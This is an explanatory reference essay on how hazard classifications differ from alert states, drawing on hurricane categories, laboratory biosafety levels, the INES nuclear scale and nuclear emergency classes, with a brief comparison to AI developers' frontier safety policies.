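# Hazard Classifications and Alert States: From Biosafety Levels to AI Safety Levels

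## Two kinds of level: how dangerous a thing is and what state a system is in

People use two kinds of numbered or named level to manage danger: hazard classifications and alert states. A hazard classification grades a thing, such as a storm, a microbe or an AI model, by the harm it could do. An alert state is the declared condition of a whole system, such as a stretch of coast or a country's armed forces, at a given time. Both usually use short scales from mild to extreme, and people often confuse them.

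Hurricanes have both kinds of level. The US National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates a hurricane from 1 to 5 by its maximum sustained wind alone. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157. Storm surge, flooding from rain and tornadoes do not count towards the rating, although any of them can kill. A hurricane warning applies to a place. The center's *Glossary of NHC Terms* defines it as an announcement that forecasters expect sustained winds of 74 mph or more somewhere within a specified area. A hurricane watch means that such winds are possible there.

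A higher-category hurricane can pose less danger to people on shore than a lower-category one. On 27 September 2025, Hurricane Humberto reached Category 5, with winds of 160 mph, about 350 miles from the northern Leeward Islands and 685 miles from Bermuda. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Humberto Advisory Number 13* (2025) listed no coastal watches or warnings. Hurricane Isaias was a Category 2 storm on the morning of 9 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias takes aim at Florida panhandle* (2026), but a hurricane warning covered the coast from just east of Biloxi, Mississippi, to Mexico Beach, Florida.

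### The terms

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with likelihood. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, reserves "intensive risk" for events of high severity and medium to low frequency, a category that makes sense only if severity and frequency can vary separately. Risk also depends on exposure. Humberto was an extreme hazard, but that evening it was hundreds of miles from the nearest house, so the immediate risk to houses was small.

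Four kinds of level recur in what follows.

| Kind of level | What it grades | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard classification | A thing, by the harm it could do, whatever is happening at the moment | A hurricane's category |
| Containment tier | A fixed set of precautions matched to a class of hazard | The biosafety levels of laboratories |
| Severity scale | An event, by how bad it was, usually during or after it | INES, the international scale for nuclear events |
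| Alert state | A whole system, by its declared condition at a given time | A hurricane warning, or DEFCON, the readiness levels of US forces |

The National Hurricane Center presents the hurricane category as an estimate of potential damage, so a Category 5 storm that dissipates at sea still counts as Category 5. The category is easy to mistake for a severity scale because its descriptions mention torn-off roofs and weeks without power. A separate report records the actual damage and casualties. Containment tiers are one step further removed from the hazard because the number describes the precautions, and a laboratory can handle a harmless microbe under precautions meant for a deadly one.

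An alert ladder is an ordered set of alert states with actions assigned to each in advance. A trigger is the observation or finding that moves a system from one level to another. De-escalation is a move to a lower level, whether by rule or by decision. Posture is the staffing, restrictions and readiness actually in force, which can differ from the declared state. For example, a coast may be under a hurricane warning before anyone there has closed their shutters.

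### The distinction in notation

Write h(x) for the class of an item x. For hurricanes, x is a storm and h(x) is a whole number from 1 to 5. Write A(t) for the alert state of a whole system at time t. An alert state depends on what the people who declare it know, so

A(t) = f(E(t)),

where E(t) is the evidence available by time t, and f is the rule or judgement that turns evidence into a state. The input to h is an item. The input to A is a moment, and the system stays the same from one moment to the next.

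For hurricanes, f cannot depend on h(x) alone, so a table of categories cannot double as a table of alerts. A third storm, Hurricane Erin, shows why. On 16 August 2025 Erin had winds of 160 mph, the same as Humberto would have in September, and so the same category. Erin was about 110 miles north of Anguilla, and the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Erin Intermediate Advisory Number 21A* (2025) listed a tropical storm watch for St. Martin, St. Barthelemy and Sint Maarten. So h(x) = 5 went with no alert for Humberto and a low-level alert for Erin, and no function of h(x) alone can return both. The order can even reverse, since Isaias had the lowest category of the three storms and the strongest alert.

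The difference came from the rest of E(t), namely each storm's location, heading and size. Erin's hurricane-force winds reached at most 30 miles from its centre, and forecasters expected that centre to pass north of the islands. The category is still part of the evidence. A classification can be one input to an alert state, or even trigger a change in it, without being an alert state itself.

Hazard classifications can be revised. They are commonly called static, and alert states dynamic, which is fair only if "static" means "does not track the current situation". One reason a classification can change is that the item itself changes. The National Hurricane Center assigns a category by the storm's intensity "at the indicated time". Isaias was a Category 2 storm on that October morning, but NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists its peak winds as 120 mph, which is Category 3. Another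 reason is that the assessment changes. After a storm, analysts review all the data, and their final wind speeds can differ from those in the advisories.

A scale can also be revised while the things it classifies stay the same. The National Hurricane Center removed storm surge ranges from the hurricane scale, along with the statements on flooding and central pressure, partly because of Hurricane Charley. Charley struck Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 storm but produced a peak surge of only about 7 feet, well below the range the old scale suggested. The agency wanted a scale that was less confusing to the public and easier to defend scientifically. The revision changed what a category meant everywhere, regardless of whether any particular coast was in danger at the time.

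### Five tests for an alert ladder

Classifications can change too, so change alone does not make a set of levels an alert ladder. The five tests below are original to this reference, and no agency or standards body has issued them.

1. It describes a system and not an item.
2. It moves both up and down on current evidence.
3. Each level has actions assigned in advance to named actors.
4. One recognised authority sets it, and everyone it binds can see it.
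5. It moves fast enough to matter.

We can't determine the state of a system from the grades of the items in it without a separate rule for combining them. For storms x₁ to xₙ, one simple rule is to use the highest grade, max h(xᵢ), as the state of the whole ocean, but this can overstate the danger. On 27 September 2025 it would have put the whole Atlantic at 5 because of a storm for which no coast was under a watch or a warning. The same rule can also understate the danger, because several moderate hazards arriving together may overwhelm a system that could cope with any one of them.

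A level that describes a system's current state must be able to fall as well as rise. A level that can only rise records the worst event so far, or the most dangerous thing yet built, which may be useful to know but cannot show whether this month is safer than last month. The rule for lowering a level can differ from the rule for raising it. For example, forecasters issue a hurricane warning because of wind, but under the National Hurricane Center's definition they can keep it in effect for dangerously high water after the winds have dropped below hurricane force.

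Each action needs a named actor because the body that declares an alert state is often not the one that must act on it. For hurricanes, local officials decide on evacuations, and local offices of the National Weather Service publish those decisions alongside other precautions. Applying this test therefore means reading the emergency plans as well as the scale. A warning with no assigned actions is still useful to people who can work out for themselves what to do, such as a homeowner boarding up windows. It is much less useful when several organisations need to act together, because each has a reason to wait for the others.

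Authority matters because if two bodies declare different states for the same system, everyone under it has to choose which one to believe. Storm forecasters deal with this by dividing up the sea. In the North Pacific, the National Hurricane Center in Miami tracks storms east of longitude 140° west, and a sister centre in Honolulu tracks those between there and the International Date Line. Visibility is part of the same test because people cannot follow a change of state they have not heard about. An alert state must be visible to the people whose conduct it is supposed to change, but not always to the general public.

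Speed is the one test that reduces to an inequality. Let d be the time from the first adequate evidence to a declaration, a the time people then need in order to act, and L the time from that same evidence until acting stops being practicable. The ladder is fast enough only if

d + a ≤ L.

L should end when people can no longer do much, which happens before the worst of the harm. The hurricane definitions are an example. Forecasters issue a hurricane watch 48 hours, and a warning 36 hours, before they expect winds of tropical storm force, which start at 39 mph. They count back from these winds rather than from hurricane-force winds because preparing becomes difficult once the weaker winds set in.

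How quickly an alert state must be updated depends on the hazard. The National Hurricane Center defines rapid intensification as a rise in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. A rise of 30 knots takes an 80-knot storm from Category 1 to Category 3, so a storm can climb two categories in less time than a warning is meant to give. A committee that reviewed the alert state every three months would miss the whole storm, though that schedule might be adequate for a danger that builds over years.

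A scheme can partly meet these tests, and failing one is not a flaw if the scheme has a different purpose. The hurricane category fails the first test because it describes a storm, but forecasters only need it to do that.

### Frontier safety policies

AI developers set out their own levels in frontier safety policies, which are published documents that link capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model, such as filters, access limits, monitoring and security. The developer tests a model and strengthens the safeguards if the results show that it has crossed a threshold; many policies also set conditions for halting deployment or development. Anthropic published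 the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). METR, which first proposed the idea, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers have also adopted tiers. California's Senate Bill 53 provides for "multiple-tiered thresholds", and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" by what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Some of these levels resemble hazard classifications because they grade a model by the harm it could enable, as OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds do. Others resemble containment tiers, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are names for sets of required safeguards. But the levels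 also resemble alert states, because a company finds from fresh test results, on a particular date, that a model has crossed a threshold and then has to change what it does, much as a coastal town does when a watch becomes a warning. A news report that a company has "reached the next level" can therefore seem to describe the state of the world, although the test results concern a single model.

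## Biosafety levels: precautions matched to the microbe and the work

Biosafety levels are four tiers of containment precautions, BSL-1 to BSL-4, for laboratories that handle microbes. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets out the US versions. Strictly, a level describes a laboratory and the way people work in it, though people often speak of "a BSL-4 virus". Microbes have their own grades, called risk groups, and a risk assessment connects a microbe's risk group to a biosafety level. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme in 2023.

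### The four levels

Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. The table follows ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a digest by an association of biosafety professionals. Most of the example microbes come from the University of Richmond's *BSL designations*, UMass Lowell's *Biosafety Level 2 (BSL-2)* and Florida State University's *BSL-4*.

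| Level | Typical microbes | Practices | Equipment and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as *E. coli* laboratory strains | Handwashing, no eating or drinking, care with sharps, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Open bench, gloves, a door to the rest of the building |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus and HIV | Limited access, training in handling pathogens, an occupational health programme | Biosafety cabinet for any procedure that may splash or create an aerosol; self-closing doors |
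| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Controlled access; no opening of live material outside a cabinet | Two self-closing doors in a row, inward airflow, hands-free sink, respirators as needed |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that cause often fatal disease with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Change of clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, daily checks of containment and life support | Air-supplied full-body suits, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, dedicated ventilation |

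A biosafety cabinet is a partly or fully enclosed workbench with filtered airflow. CDC's *BMBL 6 Appendix A* describes these cabinets as the primary means of containment. Biosafety staff call cabinets and similar equipment primary barriers because they sit between the microbe and the worker. The building is the secondary barrier, which separates the laboratory from everyone else. The upper levels also rely heavily on air pressure. A BSL-3 room has lower pressure than the corridor, so air flows in when someone opens the door. A BSL-4 suit has higher pressure than the room, so if the suit tears, air flows away from the wearer.

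Oregon State University's *BSL-1 vs BSL-2 Requirements (BMBL 6th Edition)* (2026) allows BSL-1 laboratories to be open to general building traffic, while BSL-2 laboratories restrict access during work and tell visitors about the hazards. The step from BSL-2 to BSL-3 depends largely on whether people can catch the disease by inhaling the microbe. UMass Lowell lists the typical BSL-2 routes of infection as swallowing, cuts and needle sticks, and contact with the eyes, nose or mouth. HIV kills most people who go untreated but is on the BSL-2 list, so the levels do not simply rank microbes by how deadly they are.

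### From risk group to biosafety level

A risk group is a hazard classification in the sense used earlier. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Biological Risk Assessment Resource* (2020) gives the US definitions. Microbes in Risk Group 1 (RG1) do not cause disease in healthy adults. RG2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. RG3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to treat, and they pose a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community. RG4 microbes are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment.

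Both scales run from 1 to 4, and the numbers usually match, which helps explain why people treat them as one scale. According to ASPR's *Risk Groups*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, the risk group is the primary consideration in choosing a level but not the only one. The current manual has a six-step assessment for the rest:

1. Identify the hazards of the microbe, starting from its risk group: how it infects people, how ill they become and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.
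2. Identify the hazards of the procedure, such as large volumes, high concentrations, or spinning and mixing that throw droplets into the air.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. Before work starts, review the choice with biosafety professionals and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that staff have the skills and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

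The last two steps are easy to skip because the work has already begun by then. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* makes laboratory directors or lead researchers responsible for staff proficiency, including recognising hazards and knowing how to get help in an emergency.

In the notation of the previous section, h(x) is the risk group of microbe x. Write p for the procedure and s for the staff, equipment and site. The biosafety level is then

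b = g(h(x), p, s),

where g is the risk assessment. Two laboratories can work on the same microbe at different levels without either being wrong. NIH sets limits on this freedom for research with genetically modified material. Under NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*, a local committee can raise the level above the risk group's number, but going below the prescribed minimum takes NIH's approval.

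### One virus at several levels

In May 2020, CDC issued interim guidance that set different precautions for different procedures involving SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The first column of levels below comes from a later version of that guidance, CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens*. The second comes from the guidance that replaced it, CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024), and the third from the rules of a New York medical school, Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025). ABSL is the equivalent scale for work with animals.

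| Procedure | CDC, interim guidance | CDC, minimum since December 2024 | Mount Sinai, since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tests on patient specimens | BSL-2 | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Concentrating virus from sewage | BSL-2 with BSL-3 precautions | BSL-2 | Not listed |
| Growing virus in cell culture | BSL-3 | BSL-2 | BSL-2+ |
| Infecting live animals | ABSL-3 | ABSL-2 | ABSL-3 |

Under the interim guidance, one hospital could handle the virus at two biosafety levels, depending on the work. A technician running a genetic test works mostly with extracted nucleic acid, which cannot infect anyone through the air. A researcher who grows the virus in cells ends up with far more live virus than the patient's swab contained. Concentrating virus from sewage carries an intermediate risk, so it required intermediate precautions.

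CDC and NIH changed their guidance in December 2024 because they had reassessed the virus. According to NIH, a working group from several agencies reviewed new information about the virus, immunity in the population, and the available vaccines and treatments. The reassessment therefore took account of people's immunity and medical options as well as the virus itself. CDC then withdrew its BSL-3 guidance for culture, and NIH moved the virus from RG3 to RG2 as the starting point for risk assessments. The older SARS virus and MERS remain in RG3, and CDC warns laboratories not to extend the new guidance to other coronaviruses.

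Although the virus has been reclassified, Mount Sinai requires genetic sequencing of any stock that leaves a BSL-3 laboratory, to rule out contamination with other microbes handled there. Researchers can use stock from a commercial supplier under BSL-2 practices straight away.

The precautions at each level change little between editions of the manual, although even BSL-1 gained rules in 2020, such as tying back long hair. The level assigned to a particular microbe and procedure is much less fixed. The 2020 manual moved most work with samples containing *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, up to BSL-3, but left the first culturing of patient samples at BSL-2. Laboratories such as Mount Sinai's also use "BSL-2+", a label outside the manual's four levels, for BSL-2 rooms with some stricter practices. Florida State University allows work with close relatives of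 BSL-4 microbes to move to a lower level once researchers have enough data.

### Why the WHO changed its manual

Many countries use the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory manual as a standard. Its fourth edition, published in 2020, moved away from matching risk groups to biosafety levels. It instead sets out three groups of measures: core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures where a risk assessment shows that more is needed, and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. These build on one another much as the old levels did. For example, ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* notes that every laboratory must include the design features of a core laboratory.

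WHO gave two main reasons for not letting a microbe's risk group automatically determine the biosafety level. First, the danger depends on the procedure and the concentration of the microbe as well as on the microbe itself. WHO's example was COVID-19, for which people ran rapid tests outside laboratories while other staff isolated live virus under heightened measures. Second, an automatic link may force laboratories with little money to build expensive facilities for work that does not need them, or to give up useful testing.

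WHO's approach differs less from the US one than its vocabulary suggests, since CDC and NIH also put risk assessment ahead of the numbered level. But numbered levels have practical advantages. An inspector can check a room against a list of BSL-3 features, and a researcher in one country knows roughly what a BSL-3 laboratory in another contains. WHO's approach requires more of the person doing the assessment, and the laboratories with the least money may also have the fewest people trained to do it.

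### Poliovirus: stricter precautions for an unchanged virus

The required precautions can also depend on conditions outside the laboratory, as they do for poliovirus. WHO's *Global action plan for laboratory containment of wild polioviruses* describes the chance of the virus spreading from a laboratory to the community as small, but the consequences become more serious as more countries become free of polio and vaccination declines or stops.

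The same spill can be much more dangerous in one decade than in another, depending on how many people can catch the virus and pass it on. As a simple illustration, suppose one infected person would infect six others in a population with no immunity. If 10% of people can catch and spread the virus, each case causes 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 new cases on average, and an escape dies out. If 50% can, each case causes three more on average, and the escape becomes an epidemic.

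WHO built this reasoning into *GAPIII* (2014), whose final phase calls for containing all wild polioviruses and then all Sabin viruses, the weakened live strains in the oral vaccine. Health workers have given those strains to children for decades. They need containment once oral vaccination stops because fewer people then have immunity to infection, and a weakened strain that spreads for long enough can regain the ability to paralyse.

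SARS-CoV-2 moved in the opposite direction, with immunity rising and the required level falling. In both cases b depends on something outside the laboratory, so the formula needs another input, W(t), the state of the world at time t:

b = g(h(x), p, s, W(t)).

This brings containment tiers closer to alert states. Polio containment comes closest because WHO linked the precautions to eradication milestones in advance. However, the milestones take years to reach, and the plan tightens containment as eradication advances. WHO (2022) also allowed three years for the transition to the plan's fourth edition, which took effect on 1 July 2022.

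### Outbreaks and escapes

A laboratory's biosafety level stays the same during an outbreak. When COVID-19 reached a city, staff at a BSL-2 hospital laboratory may have worked longer hours and sent some samples elsewhere, but the laboratory was still BSL-2, with the same room and precautions. CDC's guidance to culture the virus at BSL-3 stayed in place for more than four years, while infections rose and fell many times. Health authorities track outbreaks with other tools, such as the pandemic phases that WHO has used for influenza.

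The biosafety level also stays the same when a microbe gets out. In 2017, two workers at a vaccine plant in the Netherlands were exposed to wild type 2 poliovirus, two years after health authorities had declared that type eradicated. One of them became infected and excreted the virus for 29 days, and tests detected it in sewage, according to Minor in a webinar on polio containment. The urgent questions were whom the worker had met and where the sewage went, which a biosafety level does not cover.

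Separate procedures cover incidents such as spills and exposures. WHO's manual has a section on emergency and incident response. In the United States, researchers who work with genetically modified material at BSL-2 must immediately notify their biosafety committee and NIH of any spill that clearly exposes someone. The occupational health chapter of the US manual distinguishes the risk that a worker was exposed from the risk that the exposure will cause disease. A doctor needs to estimate both to decide on treatment and follow-up.

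The levels also leave open how many laboratories should hold a microbe. If each of n laboratories has an independent chance q of an escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each laboratory has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape each year, the yearly chance of at least one escape is about 9.5% with 100 laboratories and about 0.2% with two, even if all of them have the same biosafety level. After smallpox virus escaped from a British laboratory in 1978 and one person died, countries reduced the number of sites holding the virus to two, according to *Key points and Frequently asked questions on containment* (2025) from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). GPEI is now working with countries to reduce the number of sites that keep poliovirus. Having fewer sites directly lowers the total risk, and does so more reliably than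 upgrading one laboratory when dozens of others hold the same virus.

### What the system depends on

Biosafety levels work best when staff know what they are handling. The US manual summarizes individual bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites, including their known routes of infection and records of past laboratory infections. If staff misidentify a microbe, they may choose a level meant for a different one. The current edition warns that automated identification systems can misidentify the bacteria that cause anthrax and brucellosis. According to ABSA International, the manual also attributes some laboratory infections with *Brucella* to mishandling and misclassification.

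Safety equipment needs regular testing. BSL-3 facilities are tested annually, and BSL-4 staff inspect essential containment and life-support systems every day. A cabinet with a failed filter looks much like a working one, so a BSL-3 laboratory that skips its tests may have much weaker protection than its label implies. In the terms used earlier, its posture would then be below its declared tier.

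CDC describes the manual as advisory and not "a regulatory document". Binding requirements come from other sources, including federal regulations on especially dangerous "select agents" and a workplace safety standard for microbes in blood. States can add more. For example, Wadsworth Center, New York's public health laboratory, lists a state standard that requires a laboratory's director, or a delegate, to approve new and revised safety procedures before staff use them. Which rules apply depends on the microbe, the source of funding and the state, so a privately funded laboratory that works with an unlisted, unmodified microbe may face few binding biosafety rules.

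Revision is also slow. Potts, the head of a biorisk branch at NIH, says in the presentation *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* that the manual is revised when needed, with no ongoing review. Work on the sixth edition began in mid-2015, and it appeared in 2020, eleven years after the fifth. CDC can issue separate guidance for a new virus much faster, as it did for SARS-CoV-2, but early guidance has to rely on what scientists know about similar viruses. Starting with strict precautions and relaxing them later is sensible when an escape could be deadly, but it slows research on a new disease when people most need it, because BSL-3 space is scarce.

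Lists of known microbes are a poor guide to experiments that could create new dangers. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make pathogens more harmful. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces rules built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. This approach can cover unlisted pathogens, but it requires someone to predict what an experiment will produce. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

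## Nuclear power: the INES severity scale and the separate emergency classes

The nuclear industry rates the severity of accidents separately from the alert states it uses to manage its response. Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event was. The alert states are called emergency classes. A plant's operator declares one while an event is under way, and each class triggers duties that the plant and nearby authorities have planned in advance.

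### How an event gets its INES rating

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES in 1990. Accidents in the 1980s had drawn international media attention, and the experts wanted a scale that people in every country could understand, much like the scales for earthquakes. The levels below follow the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), which calls Levels 1 to 3 incidents and Levels 4 to 7 accidents.

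| Level | Name | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | Events with no safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safety provisions only |
| 2 | Incident | More seriously weakened provisions, or minor actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | The highest level an event can reach without actual consequences |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | For example, a single death from radiation |
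| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | A larger release than at Level 5 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below, so a Level 7 accident should be roughly a thousand times as severe as a Level 4. The factor of ten is not a measurement, and it is hard to say what "ten times worse" would mean when a single level covers such different events. Level 5, for example, includes both a reactor release likely to require some protective action and an abandoned radiation source that kills several people.

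Raters score an event on three criteria and use the highest score:

R = max(P, B, D),

where P is the impact on people and the environment, B is the damage to radiological barriers and controls inside a facility, and D is the loss of defence in depth, meaning the layers of protection that should stop one failure from causing harm.

For the accident levels, the INES rating depends on how much radioactive material escaped rather than on the doses people received, because a good evacuation can keep doses low even after a very large release, and a rating based on doses would then make the accident look minor. Raters convert the amount of each radioactive substance released into the amount of iodine-131 that would have the same effect, then add up the results. For smaller events, they use doses and the number of people exposed.

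The INES criterion for radiological barriers and control matters when a reactor core melts but the building around it holds. Few people outside may receive a significant dose, but the plant has come much closer to a disaster. The defence-in-depth criterion covers events in which nothing escaped and nobody was hurt, and most events are of this kind. The IAEA caps ratings under this criterion at Level 3, and lets raters add one level within that limit for problems such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture.

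The country where an event happens assigns the rating, usually through a designated national officer. Almost 80 countries have one, according to IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. Participation is voluntary, but the IAEA encourages countries to share any event at Level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plants to rate their own events. The commission sends the IAEA ratings for events at Level 2 or above and for those that attract international interest, according to NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

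Early ratings are often provisional because estimating a release can take a long time. The IAEA would rather have a quick provisional rating than leave the public to speculate, and it asks countries to explain any change when they issue the final rating.

### Why the IAEA rules out INES as a trigger

The IAEA's *The INES Scale* states that INES "is not an emergency classification system" and that nobody should use it to decide on emergency response. The main reason is that those decisions depend on factors the scale leaves out, including the weather, the number of people living nearby and how easily they can leave. A release blown out to sea calls for a different response from the same release blown towards a city, but both could get the same rating.

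The second reason is that countries rate events retrospectively, by the consequences that happened or could have happened. The IAEA notes in its manual that a provisional rating made while an event is still unfolding is likely to reflect only what has happened so far, even if a large release could follow. A plant an hour away from a major release could therefore correctly have a low rating.

INES also excludes sabotage and other malicious acts, which an emergency plan has to cover. The IAEA also says raters should not infer an INES level from the size of the emergency response, because officials may sensibly evacuate a town as a precaution and then find that little radioactive material escaped.

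### The emergency classes

In the United States, the system that does trigger action has four classes. NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines them by the condition of the plant and the response it needs. The IAEA also has four classes, but they do not exactly match the American ones. The last column of the table uses the definitions in IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024).

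| NRC class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration sets off | Closest IAEA class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety could decline, or there is a security threat | Operations staff stand ready and take the first steps towards a response | None |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff become available; outside authorities receive current information on the plant | Alert |
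| Site Area Emergency | Major failure, actual or likely, of functions that protect the public | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff report to their posts | Site area emergency |
| General Emergency | Substantial core damage, actual or imminent, or loss of physical control to attackers | Planned measures to protect the public begin | General emergency |

The IAEA has no equivalent of the Unusual Event. It adds a class called the facility emergency, between its alert and its site area emergency, for events that endanger people on the site but nobody outside it.

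Even classes with the same name can have different triggers, so two plants in different countries that both declare a site area emergency may be in different conditions. If a US plant loses all its alternating-current (AC) power for 15 minutes, the operator declares a Site Area Emergency. Under the IAEA's guidance, the same loss by itself calls for at least an alert, and it becomes a site area emergency once the reactor's cooling circuit has also lost its integrity.

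### From an instrument reading to a declared class

Operators classify emergencies using emergency action levels, which NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines as predetermined, site-specific, observable thresholds for plant conditions that result in an emergency classification. Some are instrument readings, such as a coolant level or a radiation dose rate. Others are easily recognised events, such as a fire or an earthquake.

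Most of the current US action levels come from guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association. NEI (2024) revised that guidance, and the NRC endorsed the revision in September 2025. For example, the guidance sets a series of action levels for loss of electrical power, which reactors need to pump cooling water even after they shut down. If the emergency circuits lose all power from outside the plant for 15 minutes, the operator declares an Unusual Event. If only one source of AC power remains for 15 minutes, so that one more failure would cut off power to the safety systems, the operator declares an Alert. If no source remains for 15 minutes, the operator declares a Site Area Emergency. The 15-minute condition keeps a brief outage from triggering a declaration.

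A second series uses the radiation dose that people could receive at or beyond a set point, such as the site boundary. The thresholds are 10 millirem for an Alert, 100 for a Site Area Emergency and 1,000 for a General Emergency. The last is the bottom of the range at which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises early action to protect the public. Each step is tenfold, as in INES, but staff calculate the dose from the actual weather and can do so before anyone has received it.

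From the first reading, the process runs as follows:

1. The control room sees that a reading or event may have crossed an action level.
2. Staff check it against the plant's table. If several action levels apply, the highest class counts.
3. The shift manager or emergency director declares the class. Cooper Nuclear Station, a plant in Nebraska, commits in its emergency plan to do this within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available.
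4. The plant notifies state and local authorities. NRC rules require it to be able to do so within 15 minutes of the declaration.
5. Those authorities decide whether to alert the public and what to tell people to do.

Each class also has an action level based on the judgement of the person in charge, to cover dangerous situations that nobody foresaw when writing the table.

The time limits affect which measurements can serve as triggers. NEI dropped one action level that required staff to collect a sample of liquid waste and analyse it in a laboratory, because the analysis could take several hours and the assessment period is 15 minutes.

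NEI also removed several minor triggers. A tornado that strikes a plant's protected area no longer counts as an Unusual Event by itself, but it still does if it cuts off outside power. Plants can handle such events with ordinary procedures, and activating an emergency plan would add little. Low-level declarations were already fairly common. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counted 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in the United States in 2013, and nothing more serious.

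### Declaring an emergency before the release

The highest class, general emergency, has to be declared early because evacuation is slow. IAEA guidance is based on the physical barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Most reactors have three: the fuel with its metal cladding, the reactor's cooling circuit, and the containment building. The IAEA advises declaring a general emergency as soon as the first two have failed, or when staff expect them to, even if the containment building is still intact and there has been no significant release.

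The inequality from the first section, d + a ≤ L, shows why this matters. National experts consulted by the IAEA suggested about ten hours as a reasonable time for authorities to carry out the first steps of an evacuation, counted from when the decision-maker receives the recommendation. Add the two American 15-minute limits, and L has to be at least

0.25 + 0.25 + 10 = 10.5 hours.

The first adequate warning sign has to appear about ten and a half hours before the release for people to evacuate in time. If it appears later, evacuation may be the wrong choice. The IAEA advises against evacuating hospitals and nursing homes when a release is expected soon and likely to last only a few hours, because the move itself can kill vulnerable patients.

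Officials also want to know when a release will start, how long it will last and how far it will reach. The IAEA wants protective measures to begin while specialists are still working on these questions.

The rules for lowering the class are more cautious than the rules for raising it. An expected failure is enough to raise the class, but specialists forecasting how the accident will develop can count repaired or replacement equipment only once it is confirmed to be connected and working. This makes sense because an unnecessary evacuation does harm, but calling one off in reliance on a pump that turns out not to work could do far more.

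The classes meet all five tests for an alert ladder, but each class applies only to a single plant. Operators in two states can declare different classes on the same day, and no combined class exists for all the reactors in the country. The planning around the classes may also become less uniform. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed offering performance-based emergency planning to all types of reactor and letting planning zones vary with a plant's design.

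### Fukushima: two records of one accident

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by TEPCO, and three reactors eventually melted down. Japan had its own emergency law instead of the four classes, but it similarly required the government to declare an emergency after certain plant failures. The times of the declarations and orders below come from Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

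| Japanese time, 2011 | Emergency declarations and evacuation orders | INES rating |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 16:36 | TEPCO judges that the failures meet the legal test for a nuclear emergency | |
| 11 March, 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency | |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuation within 3 km; people within 10 km told to stay indoors | |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuation within 10 km | |
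| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuation within 20 km | |
| By 13 March | | Level 4 for Unit 1 |
| 18 March | | Level 5 |
| 12 April | | Level 7 |

The timeline *Fukushima Daiichi* gives 13 March for the Level 4 rating, and the website Year of AI gives 12 April for Level 7.

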